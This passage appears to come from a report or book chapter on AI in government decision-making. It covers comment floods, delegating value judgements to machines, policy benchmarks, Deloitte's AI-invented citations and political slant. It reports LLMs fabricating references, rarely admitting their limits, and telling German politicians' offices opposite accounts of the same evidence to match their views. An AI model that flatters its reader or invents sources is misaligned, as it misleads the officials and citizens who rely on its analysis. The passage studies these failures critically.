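Software makes comments easier to produce as well as to read. In June 2025, Southern California's air quality regulator was considering fees on gas heaters, which it expected to prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. It received more than 20,000 emails opposing the fees. Consultants had organised the emails through CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered" campaign platform, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026).

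The evidence that AI wrote a flood of fake comments in this case is weaker than people often suggest. After the newspaper first published the story, CiviClick's chief executive told it that AI had not written the campaign's letters. The regulator contacted a small number of the supposed senders, and five replied: two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three knew nothing about one. Those replies are a good reason to investigate, but they are too few to show how many of the 20,000 were false. *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, describes a similar case in the San Francisco Bay Area, where ten residents said that emails sent in their names were forged. California lawmakers have asked the state's attorney general to investigate the Southern California campaign, according to CleanTechnica's *California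 lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026).

The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5. Agency insiders thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote, but the board also faced other pressures. According to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, an earlier version of the same newspaper report, a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue, and many of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting objected to the cost.

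A tool like Consult would probably have put most of the emails under "cost" and accurately reported cost as the main theme, but it could not have shown whether the people named had sent them. Even if all 20,000 emails were genuine, they would represent about 0.1 per cent of the district's 17 million residents. A board that had to answer each distinct argument, instead of weighing the number of letters, would have been harder to mislead. It would have had to say whether the fees were too high for households, and repeating that objection 20,000 times would not have strengthened it. But campaigners could use language models to write thousands of different technical objections, each needing an answer, which would burden even a board that ignored the totals.

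Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, suggested to Stokel-Walker that governments could prevent floods of comments by letting each citizen comment only once. Enforcing that limit would mean checking identities, which might deter people who have reason to fear speaking openly, such as tenants criticising a public landlord.

Two bills in the US House of Representatives deal with technology in rulemaking. H.R. 67 would require the White House's regulatory office to issue guidance on using technology to review existing rules, according to Congress Docket's *Modernizing Retrospective Regulatory Review* (2025). A House committee approved the bill in May 2025. Only the second, H.R. 9643, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), covers public comments, specifically mass and computer-generated ones. Agencies would have to verify, as far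 as possible, that a person submitted each electronic comment, and label those from a mass campaign. They could then publish one sample of a mass comment with the number of identical or "substantively identical" copies. The White House budget office would advise agencies on software for finding such comments.

The bill states that it does not affect how agencies consider mass comments, and it would spare readers thousands of duplicates. Its check for a human sender might not catch a person who submits letters in other people's names, as the three Californians' answers suggest may have happened. Agencies could also misjudge which comments are substantively the same. If 3,000 tenants send a standard letter and one adds that her building's wiring has caused two fires, software might group her letter with the rest. The agency could then publish a copy that doesn't mention the fires, and outsiders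 could not find the mistake.

### Unread comments and machine-read comments

Supporters can reply that using software that fails in all these ways is still better than leaving comments unread, and for very large consultations they are often right. If officials would otherwise read 1,000 of the 10,000 bus pass replies, chosen at random, they have a 10 per cent chance of seeing the lawyer's letter. Software that recognised such letters only three times in ten would triple that chance, provided that officials read what it flagged.

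The reply is much weaker for small consultations. The Department for Transport reports that users also liked CAT for surveys with fewer than 50 responses, partly because it saved time. But one official can read 50 short responses in an afternoon. Machine analysis here replaces a full human reading instead of a partial one, so the public may get less human attention than it would have otherwise.

Machine analysis can also let a government claim more than it has done. A minister who has read a tenth of 10,000 replies can hardly say she has considered them all. If a machine has counted the themes in every reply, she can say the government "analysed every response", even if no official has seen the lawyer's letter.

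Some safeguards that take fairly little work would strengthen the supporters' answer. Officials could read every reply that the software marks as fitting no theme. At 4.5 per cent, that would be 450 replies, or 15 hours' work at two minutes each. People could code a random sample before seeing the machine's labels, which would give an unbiased measure of its accuracy. Officials could read detailed submissions from lawyers, bus companies and disability groups in full, whatever theme the software gave them. The region could also publish the replies, without personal details, with their assigned themes, so that a charity could repeat the analysis and look for omissions.

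Participants could also check the results. Dembrane, a European product, transcribes small-group discussions and analyses them while people are still in the room, so that they can correct its account of what they said, according to Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026). An online consultation could do something similar by emailing respondents the themes and stance the software had assigned to their replies. The young carer might then find that the software had filed her complaint about proof of address under "general support". She could correct the label, but an official would still have to decide whether to change the rule and explain the decision to her.

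## The case against delegating political judgement

Most of the proposals for machine analysis leave the final decision to an official. DOGE's documents insist that HUD's own staff decide which rules to repeal, and Koster and colleagues want elected representatives to keep control of policy. Opponents doubt that a human signature is enough. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Ranking policies requires someone to weigh competing values, such as total employment and help for the poorest.
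2. In a democracy, people whom citizens authorise and can remove must do that weighing.
3. Citizens can neither authorise a machine in this sense nor remove it.
4. Officials who rely on a machine can let it do the weighing while they still sign the decision.
5. Such reliance therefore removes accountability.

If the argument against delegating political judgement is sound, a minister should not let software choose between two policies, even if the software predicts the effects of both perfectly.

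### How much a job for the poorest should count

Suppose the region can spend its £20 million either on the bus pass or on a wage subsidy for employers who hire young people. Everyone accepts these estimates:

| Policy | Additional young people in work | From the poorest fifth of households | From other households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus pass | 1,500 | 900 | 600 |
| Wage subsidy | 2,000 | 400 | 1,600 |

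The subsidy creates more jobs, and the pass creates more jobs for the poorest. To rank them, someone has to decide how much a job for the poorest fifth counts compared with any other job. If it counts w times as much, then:

value of the bus pass = 600 + 900w

value of the wage subsidy = 1,600 + 400w

The pass wins only if a job for the poorest fifth counts more than twice as much as any other job. If every job counts equally, the subsidy wins by 2,000 to 1,500. If a job for the poorest fifth counts three times as much, the pass wins by 3,300 to 2,800.

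Better data can change the other numbers, but no data can determine what value the region should give w. If the pass turned out to help 800 people from the poorest fifth instead of 900, for example, w would have to exceed 2.5 for the pass to be the better option.

Economists might reply that they can estimate w from how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. The constant η measures this in the utility function that the AI Economist used. Suppose the poorer household lives on £12,000 a year and the other on £30,000, and a job adds the same small amount to either income. Then w is 2.5 raised to the power η. If η is 1, w is 2.5 and the pass wins, but if η is 0.5, w is about 1.6 and the subsidy wins.

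Researchers can estimate η from how people save or insure themselves, which shows how a person trades their own money between good times and bad. Using those choices to decide between two people also requires the moral assumption that the region should maximise total satisfaction. People who think the worst off should come first, or that income should depend on effort, will reject that assumption. Residents could name their own w in a survey, but the assembly would still have to decide whether to adopt the average.

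Some comparisons don't need such a decision. If only jobs mattered, a scheme that put 2,600 young people into work, 950 of them from the poorest fifth, would beat both the pass and the subsidy whatever weight the region gave to the poorest. Correcting a wrong cross-reference in a regulation also involves hardly any weighing of values. The argument therefore applies where one option is better in some ways and worse in others, and many uses of machine analysis don't involve that kind of choice.

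### Rule by those who know best

The second premise, that people whom citizens authorise and can remove must do the weighing, conflicts with "epistocracy", the old idea that the most knowledgeable people should rule. The philosopher David Estlund showed how easily one can end up endorsing it. If we judge a way of making decisions by whether it produces good outcomes, and some people know more than others about which outcomes are good and how to reach them, then giving those people power should make decisions more legitimate. Estlund rejects this conclusion because the public must be able to understand and accept the reasons for a procedure that rules them.

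The case for epistocracy is also weaker for values than for facts. A labour economist knows more than a bus driver about how many jobs a subsidy will create. It is much less clear that the economist knows better how much weight a policy should give the poorest, unless one believes that such questions have correct answers and that training in economics helps to find them.

Taken literally, though, the premise is too strong. Judges, central bankers and regulators weigh competing values all the time, and voters cannot remove most of them directly. Democracies accept this because elected bodies create these offices, limit their powers and can change the limits. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) points out that American administrative law sharply limits agencies even where they have more expertise than Congress and the courts. A more defensible version would let unelected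 people weigh competing values under a mandate that elected representatives set and can withdraw.

### Danaher's threat of algocracy

The best-known philosophical objection to government by algorithm builds on Estlund's argument. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher uses "algocracy" as a neutral term for a system in which algorithms structure and constrain how people take part in public decisions. A tax office whose software recommends people for audit would be partly algocratic even if an inspector approved every recommendation.

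Danaher distinguishes two concerns about such systems: hiddenness, meaning that governments collect and use people's data without their knowledge or consent, and opacity, meaning that the systems may work in ways human reason cannot follow. His argument rests on opacity. He argues that legitimate decision-making must allow people to participate in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by limiting both.

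Danaher fears that governments will adopt one AI system after another for good reasons, such as speed and accuracy, until officials depend on them as Amazon's warehouse workers depend on their software. That software assigns each item to whatever shelf has room, so very different products end up side by side. The workers understand that this saves space and time, but they cannot find anything without the software.

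Danaher argues that complex systems can be too hard for even their programmers to understand, and that where programmers do understand a system but the public does not, citizens are merely ruled by experts instead of by an algorithm. Human review has the same problem, because citizens and judges would need experts to tell them what the software had done.

He does not want to abolish these systems. Software can help an understaffed tax office find evaders, and it may be less biased than the officials it assists. He also considers giving citizens their own AI assistants to interpret what governments do. But he notes that in chess, strong human players sometimes made worse partners for a computer because they overruled it too often. If people must defer to an assistant to get good results, they might be no more involved in the decision than before.

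Danaher's objection is different from the argument about weighing values. A contractor might enter w = 1 in a spreadsheet that any assembly member could understand, but nobody answerable to voters would have chosen that weight. The region could instead use an opaque model to forecast jobs and let the assembly choose w. Elected members would then make the value judgement, but Danaher would still object if they could not scrutinise the forecast.

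### Whether citizens could authorise a machine

Philosophers disagree about whether Danaher has found the real problem. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because secretive or incomprehensible rulers go on to violate their duties to the public and the public's rights. An algorithm does not seem to have such duties, so the standards for human rulers apply to it with less force, and critics need a new explanation of why rule by algorithm would be illegitimate. This objection is good when applied to a machine that governs alone, but weaker when applied to a minister who relies on one, because she still has those duties.

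Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that the most popular objections to rule by experts do not apply to an AI that makes better decisions than any human. He offers a new objection, that a people, as distinct from the individuals in it, needs the chance to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. Suppose the region argues for a year and then chooses the bus pass because its citizens have decided to put the poorest first. On Donahue's view, they have achieved something together that they would not have if a machine had picked the same policy. This objection applies however accurate the machine becomes. But a citizen who urgently needs a job may reasonably care more about getting the right policy than about who deserves credit for it.

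The claim that citizens cannot authorise or remove a machine is doubtful if taken literally. A parliament could pass a law putting software in charge of a budget, and a later parliament could switch it off. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave a chatbot called Diella the title of minister to reduce corruption in public procurement. Voters who dislike the results can remove Rama, but losing office would not be a penalty for a chatbot.

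In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) make a version of the objection that this point does not refute. They argue that a human must remain answerable for some decisions, a "non-delegable core", however capable the technology becomes. They leave open whether AI systems can exercise something like practical judgement. Their claim is about the accountability that decisions exercising governing authority require, rather than the quality of a machine's output. In this version, the third premise is that a machine cannot answer for the weights it applies, which is easier to defend than the claim that citizens could never authorise it.

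### How the weighing moves to the machine

Officials can hand over the choice of w to an LLM without noticing. Suppose an official asks an LLM whether the pass or the subsidy is better value, and the LLM recommends the subsidy because that option creates 500 more jobs for the same money. The official sends the recommendation to the minister, who signs it. The recommendation follows if w is 1, but nobody in the region has chosen that weight.

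Tests suggest that LLMs often favour a higher total over a more equal distribution. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) describes a simulation in which 20 models distributed tasks among varied recipients and had to balance overall return against equality. Most favoured productivity even when the result was severe inequality. Their choices also changed easily when researchers limited the length of the answer or added social pressure to the prompt. An official who got a different recommendation after asking for a shorter memo would have little idea how the model had weighed productivity against equality.

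*Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) examines how GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divide social budgets for Spain and Germany. All four departed from the countries' actual budgets in similar ways. The paper attributes this to the models mirroring public debate, in which housing and youth unemployment receive far more attention than contributory pensions and healthcare. These departures are not necessarily mistakes, since a government may want to change its budget. But no politician chose the models' priorities, whereas voters can question the politicians who set the existing budgets.

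Even researchers who look for a model's preferences may find them unstable. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) infers models' attitudes to risk from their choices between investment portfolios. The models responded fairly coherently to economic content, but they often treated identical portfolios differently when the labels or list order changed. The paper warns that anyone who delegates an allocation to a model also delegates authority to preferences they may never have observed. If the same weakness affects policy choices, the region's decision could depend on whether the official listed the pass or the subsidy first.

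The influence can also work through conversation. In an experiment in *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), participants played a mayor dividing money between public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They discussed the task with a liberal, conservative or neutral model, without being told which. Each participant still made the allocation personally, as a minister would. Because the models are now old and the participants were members of the public, not experienced ministers, the experiment shows how influence might enter a decision but not how much to expect in government.

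The fourth premise is only that reliance can shift the weighing. A minister who notices the missing weight, sets w to 3 and chooses the pass has not delegated any political judgement. How often officials' review becomes nominal is an empirical question.

### What remains of accountability

A minister who signs a machine's recommendation for a subsidy remains partly accountable in Bovens's sense, because the assembly can still question her and voters can still remove her. But if a member asks why jobs for the poorest counted no more than other jobs, she cannot give her reason, because she never considered the question. She can look for a justification afterwards, but even a good one will not explain the decision. So the assembly can punish her without learning why the region chose the subsidy.

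*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes the extreme case as "governance by no one", in which algorithmic decisions have no justification, no identifiable author and no meaningful way for people to have them reconsidered. The bus decision is not yet such a case, because the minister's signature gives it an author, at least formally.

Politicians can also make a judgement themselves and then try to shift responsibility for it to a machine. In 2020, when the pandemic prevented school exams in the UK, an algorithm assigned the results. After a public outcry, the prime minister, Boris Johnson, blamed a "mutant algorithm". Helen Margetts of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, told Tech Monitor that it was a statistical method that did more or less what policymakers had asked.

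### Public Citizen's case for abstention

In *Don't Believe the Hype*, written in May 2026 for the American consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, Elizabeth Skerry states that the group opposes agencies' use of AI "at any stage of the rulemaking process". That includes finding subjects for rules, drafting them, estimating their effects, analysing comments and reviewing old rules.

One of Skerry's objections is that AI cannot make moral decisions as human beings do. Officials who write a rule may have to make such value judgements, for example when they decide how much clean air is worth when it has no price, or whether a company's conduct is wrong enough to prohibit.

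Most of her other reasons are practical. LLMs predict which words are likely to appear together, she writes, and have none of the knowledge of staff who have written rules for decades. They invent legal cases and citations. They also draw on everything in their training data, including junk science, instead of only the evidence the agency has collected for the rule. Officials would have to check every item and search for evidence the software had missed, which Skerry thinks would probably take longer than having experts do the work from the start. She adds that agencies hardly need help finding subjects for rules, because corporate and political opposition is the larger obstacle. The nine-year argument over truck speed limiters supports this point.

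Skerry's claim about checking is plausible for a new aviation standard, where a missing study could be dangerous. It is much less plausible for a list of wrong cross-references, each of which an official can look up in a minute, and she offers no measurements for either case. The objections about errors will weaken if the software improves. Skerry partly concedes this when she rejects using AI "as it currently exists" to estimate the effects of rules. The objection about value judgements would remain, but it does not justify keeping AI out of tasks that involve hardly any.

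Avoiding AI also has drawbacks. Engin and colleagues argue that a government fails the public if it declines to use a capable system that would materially improve people's lives. An agency without enough lawyers to review its old rules will leave some harmful ones in force. Skerry accepts that agencies are likely to use AI anyway, and proposes conditions for its use, including disclosure, human verification and compliance with existing administrative law.

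### Economists and published weights

Supporters can reply that ministers have always relied on analysis they could not check. An economist who compares the two schemes by total jobs sets w at 1, just as an LLM would by making the same comparison. If delegating to machines is wrong for this reason, so is relying on much ordinary policy advice.

Danaher accepts that governments already defer to experts, but he sees this as a compromise and doubts that it is worth preserving. He also warns that data-mining could widen the gap between those who understand a decision and those it affects. Economists also differ from software in that the assembly can summon an economist, ask why she counted all jobs equally and call another who disagrees.

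Officials can also refuse a minister's instructions. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) describes government institutions as places where people with different judgements and incentives contest decisions, and argues that a liberal state depends on this internal resistance. If the minister demands a one-sided case for the subsidy, an economist may object in writing or resign, while a compliant AI system will produce it. However, resistance from unelected civil servants can also obstruct a policy that voters want.

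A better reply is that machines could make value judgements easier to see. If jobs are all that matters, a minister who chooses the pass after a "balanced judgement" has implied that w is greater than 2, but she never has to say so. Suppose instead that she must enter a value for w before the software ranks the schemes, and that the software then publishes it. If she enters 3, the opposition can argue for 1.5 and show that the subsidy would then rank first. It can also ask why the housing minister used 1.2 last month.

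In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk argues that disclosing the technical details of algorithmic systems mostly empowers experts, because few citizens can use a list of a model's parameters. She wants governments to justify how a system distributes benefits and burdens across the population, in terms the public can understand and by standards set through politics. Publishing w would meet part of that demand, because citizens could argue that the region values poor people's jobs too little without knowing how the forecasting model works.

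This reply works only if the software uses the number. A spreadsheet does, and anyone can check it. An LLM that writes "I gave jobs for the poorest twice the weight" may have produced its recommendation in some other way, and the experiments with relabelled portfolios suggest that irrelevant details could affect the recommendation. Explicit weights can also make political agreement harder. One party may support the bus pass to help the poor and another to reduce traffic, and they can vote for it together as long as they don't have to agree on the weights.

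### Public acceptance and authorisation

Citizens might also choose to delegate. Legislatures already tie some pensions to inflation by formula, so no minister has to decide each year's increase. The regional assembly could similarly vote to set w at 2.5 for the next four years and let software rank employment schemes by that rule. Elected members would have chosen the weight, and a later assembly could change it. A vote to adopt whatever an LLM recommends would be different, because members would be approving weights they had not seen.

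In a 2019 survey reported in the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019), a quarter of Europeans preferred AI to politicians for making policy decisions. A 2020 survey by IE University in Spain found that 51 per cent of Europeans favoured cutting the number of members of their national parliament and replacing them with an algorithm, according to Tech Monitor. The question combined two proposals, so some of the 51 per cent may have wanted fewer politicians more than they wanted an algorithm.

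Young Americans gave a similar answer in late 2025. Rasmussen Reports' *(POLL) 41% of young voters say they’d give AI government power* (2025) found that 41 per cent of likely voters aged 18 to 39 would take power from most human lawmakers and give an advanced AI control of most policy decisions, while 49 per cent were opposed. The poll covered 1,496 people, according to The Christian Post's *Survey*. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, sponsored the poll and that the question began "If AI continues to improve", so respondents were judging a better system than any they had used.

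Surveys of American adults in general have found much less enthusiasm. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 60 per cent opposed giving AI any role in decisions about how to govern the country, although 74 per cent wanted it to help with weather forecasts (Axios, *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything*, 2025). Weimer (2026) reports in *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* that three-quarters of Americans think AI cannot make ethical decisions.

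Respondents to the most recent survey made a similar distinction between assistance and control. Researchers led by a team at Rutgers University questioned 5,154 American adults in July and August 2026. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72 per cent had used a major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or medical priority. However, 34 per cent would let it assist with hiring and 26 per cent with parole. These are decisions about individuals, and people might feel differently about a budget. The respondents came from an online panel rather than a random sample, though the researchers adjusted the results to match the population.

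Even a large majority in a poll would not give a machine authority. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) warns against treating public acceptance as proof of legitimacy, and its published version finds democratic authorisation a more promising basis for it. The Europeans who told IE University that an algorithm should replace some legislators had not seen the algorithm or chosen its weights, and they had no way to vote it out if they changed their minds.

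## Whether the analysis is accurate and politically even-handed

A machine-written briefing on the bus pass could mislead the regional assembly in three ways. It could include a false claim, such as that a trial elsewhere raised youth employment by 4 per cent, when nobody ran such a trial. It could omit the one good study that found no effect. Or it could be slanted even if every sentence were true and every major study included, for example by calling the pass "a subsidy for students who already travel" instead of "help for young people to reach work", and recommending against it.

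Invented references, missing studies and political slant are all hard to see in fluent text. An LLM gives an invented reference plausible authors, a journal and page numbers, so readers notice only if they know the field or look it up. Even if only 2 per cent of an LLM's references are invented, a report with 150 references has about a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one invented reference. A reader could also check all 150 without noticing that the most important study is missing. Readers who share a report's slant are the least likely to notice it, because they take a framing they agree with for plain description.

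### Three benchmarks for government work

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Three recent benchmarks test LLMs on policy or for use in government, and they mostly check whether the models make false statements.

*PolicyLLM* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents PolicyBench, a set of nearly 21,000 questions about Chinese and American federal policies. Some test memory of facts, such as the date an agreement took effect. Others test understanding of a policy's aims, the groups it affects and the institutions involved. The rest ask the model to apply a policy to a case, such as what a pipeline operator must do during a leak. Most are multiple-choice or true-or-false questions, and other LLMs mark the open-ended answers.

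The best of the 11 models, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 66.3 per cent. Every model scored lowest on memory, between 42 and 62 per cent, although Bao and colleagues' conclusion lists recall among the models' strengths. Scores for applying policies ranged from 66 to 80 per cent. Human experts scored 88 per cent on understanding and 90 per cent on application in a sample of 120 questions, but they could consult the policy texts. Bao and colleagues attribute the models' poor recall to facts stored unreliably during training, which implies that the models worked without the texts, whereas an official could usually give the model the document.

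*POLIS-Bench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tied each question to a passage in a Chinese or English policy document. Models had to find and interpret a clause, propose a solution to a concrete problem, or judge whether something complied with the rules. DeepSeek-R1 again did best, with 77 per cent, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 71. Models did worst at judging compliance, averaging 56 per cent on Chinese policies and 60 per cent on English ones. In one case the policy mentioned compliance requirements without spelling them out, and two small models invented a clause about data privacy.

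Yang and colleagues also measured how closely each answer resembled the reference answer in meaning and expression. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored highest of the 11 models on similarity but lowest on accuracy, at 40 per cent. An answer can therefore sound like the policy and still be wrong, which Yang and colleagues call "false success".

They then trained another small model on 2,500 of the benchmark's questions, which raised its accuracy on the remaining 558 from 53 to about 96 per cent. But they had drawn several questions from each document and then split the questions at random, so many test questions probably concerned documents the model had already seen, and a government should not expect the same accuracy on a new policy.

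The Dutch evaluation, *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, 2026), concerns a different weakness, a model's failure to admit its limits. The team worked with the City of Amsterdam to compare more than 30 models in Dutch on accuracy, social bias, cost and other criteria. City experts said that a model may fail to answer as long as it admits its limits, so the team wrote 530 prompts that a model should not simply answer, for example because they contain a false premise or need more recent information.

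GPT-5 scored highest for factual accuracy, at 0.76, and lowest for honesty. Its answers acknowledged its limits on only 14 per cent of the prompts, compared with 43 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-4o. No model scored above the third of five grades for honesty. If an official asked how many young people used a bus route last month, a model like this would probably give a number instead of saying it could not know. Samson and colleagues switched off or minimised the models' step-by-step reasoning, so GPT-5 may do better in ordinary use.

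Developers have released stronger models since all three tests. Both PolicyBench and POLIS-Bench included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is several generations older than the Claude Opus 5.5 that Park and colleagues used in their simulations. Newer models would probably score higher on facts and on applying rules. It is less clear that they would be more honest, because several of the newest models in the Dutch test admitted their limits less often than older ones.

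### Questions without an answer key

Answer keys can be a problem even for arithmetic questions. In one PolicyBench question, the federal government pays 80 per cent of a $2 million disaster-relief project. Costs rise by 1.91 per cent, and the question asks how much the local government pays. The key gives $7,640, which is the local share of the increase. A model that gave the local share of the whole project, $407,640, would be marked wrong, although that is also a reasonable reading of the question.

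Better wording would fix that question, but not one about which goal matters more. Another item asks which part of Washington's housing strategy conflicts with the US housing secretary's goal of reducing reliance on government aid, and the answer key gives funding for emergency rental assistance. Checking a model's answer against the key can show whether it spotted the conflict, but doesn't settle whether the goal or the assistance should give way.

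The choice between the bus pass and the wage subsidy raises the same difficulty, because it depends on how much a job for the poorest should count. Marking "wage subsidy" as correct in a benchmark would build one answer to that political question into the answer key. Using an LLM to compare a model's recommendation with a reference answer does not help, because it measures agreement with whoever wrote the reference. Markers can still check whether the figures are right, whether the model covered the main options, and whether its recommendation follows from the weights it was given.

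### Deloitte's review for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, an IT system used to penalise jobseekers who do not meet their obligations. The review had to check whether the system worked as law and policy intended. Deloitte delivered its 237-page final report in July 2025 under a contract worth A$440,000 (about US$290,000).

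Chris Rudge, who studies health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the Deloitte report cited a book by his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford with a title outside her field. He concluded that either AI had invented the book or it was "the world's best kept secret" (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*).

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released letters and emails that include a journalist's list of errors in the report. The report cited two books by Crawford and an article by Carolyn Adams that did not exist, and it cited one of the books on five pages. It gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney and used that article to support a principle of system design, although the article criticises excessive conditions on welfare. The report also attributed an invented quotation to a Federal Court judge.

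Deloitte explained the errors in a letter released by the Department of Finance. Its staff had used two generative AI tools just before delivery, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. They had given the software the full list of sources, but it still cited works that did not exist. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. A government rule limiting AI to clerical work would not have prevented the false citations, because formatting citations is clerical work.

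The employment department had agreed to a different use of AI, analysing the system's computer code. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary, complained that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed references without telling the department that AI had caused the errors. She asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587, about 22 per cent of the contract, and it did. The finance department told senators that it had learned of the errors from the press, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025).

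Deloitte produced a corrected version in September 2025. Its covering letter lists new citations, a revised account of the court case and a note on the agreed use of AI to analyse code. The list does not mention the tools that had caused the errors. Karp, a journalist at the Australian Financial Review, reported that the corrected version contained new citation errors, and that two academics whose work it now cited doubted that their work was relevant. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced the report again in February 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

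Deloitte maintains that none of the corrections affects its findings. That may be true, since much of the review concerned computer code. Graphic Online's *Deloitte to pay money back after using AI to write $440,000 report* notes that Rudge himself hesitated to call the whole report illegitimate, because its conclusions agree with other evidence. But if a finding is unaffected when its cited source turns out not to exist, it was never based on that source.

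Deloitte's Canadian firm faced similar criticism in November 2025, when journalists found that its health workforce plan for the province of Newfoundland and Labrador cited papers that do not exist.

### Measures of political slant

Researchers mainly measure political slant in three ways.

| Method | What testers do | What they count as slant |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Make the model agree or disagree with political statements | Answers closer to some parties' positions than to others' |
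| Paired prompts | Send the same request from opposing sides, such as essays for and against free bus travel | A better, longer or less hedged answer for one side |
| Partisan ratings | Ask people with different politics to judge the answers | Answers that readers see as favouring one side |

Models usually come out on the left when they answer political questionnaires. Samson and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which ChatGPT came closest to the green parties in the Netherlands and Germany, and a 2025 study that compared commercial models with German party positions and found that all the models had a left-green tendency. Chen and colleagues (2026) used parliamentary votes instead of a questionnaire, including votes by 15 Dutch parties on 2,701 motions. They found that models leaned left or were near the centre.

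Most results from paired prompts are more reassuring. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts. It rated Gemini 2.5 Pro even-handed on 97 per cent of pairs, Grok 4 on 96, its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 94, GPT-5 on 89 and Llama 4 on 66. Anthropic has an interest in the result and used one of its own models as the main grader, although two competitors scored higher than Claude. A month earlier, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30 per cent less political bias than their predecessors, also on its own test.

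In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Republicans and Democrats both saw a left-leaning slant in most models. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, readers saw less slant.

These results can all be correct because the methods measure different things. A model might write equally good essays for and against the bus pass, and so do well on paired prompts. The same model might support the pass when it has to choose, so a questionnaire would place it on the left. If its usual briefing begins with the benefits for poorer passengers, conservative readers might call the briefing slanted even though it makes no recommendation.

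Each method also uses a different definition of neutrality, and none quite suits policy analysis. The midpoint between parties depends on which parties a country has, so a centrist answer in the Netherlands could count as left-wing in the United States. Partisan readers may call an accurate briefing biased when the evidence goes against a policy they support. A model can score well on paired prompts by defending a weak claim as skilfully as a strong one. If one essay argues that the bus pass would cost nothing and the other that it would cost £20 million, treating them equally would be even-handed but inaccurate.

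The City of Amsterdam's evaluation does not measure political slant at all. The city's experts considered it important but less urgent than other criteria.

### AlgorithmWatch's tests with officials' prompts

A model with no fixed political leaning can still give slanted advice if it adapts to the person asking. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* describes small-scale tests by AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group that works in Germany and Switzerland. Some official guidance advises civil servants to include context in prompts, such as which minister they are briefing. AlgorithmWatch changed that context and compared the answers.

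In one test, a model drafted replies to emails about AI regulation from the offices of two German politicians. Both emails asked for an evidence-based answer. The model concluded that the evidence better supported strong rules when replying to the Social Democrat's office, which favoured them, and caution when replying to the Christian Democrat's office, which worried about the burden on business. It expressed medium confidence both times. Because the emails differed in both the politician's name and the views expressed, the test cannot show which changed the answer. Either way, two committee members could have received opposite accounts of the same evidence, each confirming what its reader already thought.

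Another test changed only the stated source of an argument for nuclear power. The model rated the argument's strength at 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to a Swiss economic research institute, and at 0.58 when it named the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model's stated reason was that the foundation was unlikely to take this position. That is a good reason to doubt the attribution, but it does not make the argument weaker. Many people would be more impressed by an argument that had persuaded an opponent.

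AlgorithmWatch stresses that such reversals did not happen every time and that its tests do not show how common they are. To find out, researchers would need the prompts officials write, which governments rarely release. The British government disclosed seven prompts by its technology secretary, then rejected broader requests as "vexatious". Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told a newspaper that he often uses chatbots for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch asked for his prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister.

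### Who may correct a slant

Research from 2024 that Samson and colleagues cite found that models acquire much of their political slant after the initial training on large amounts of text, when developers train them further on examples of good answers. It also found that further training could move a model towards other political positions. Developers can therefore reduce or create a slant, and a government that buys their models can press them to do either.

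In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Its stated aim is to stop ideological agendas from making AI less accurate and reliable. Federal agencies may buy only LLMs that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order defines neutral models as "nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. They can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions and test results. The order does not regulate the models that companies offer to the public.

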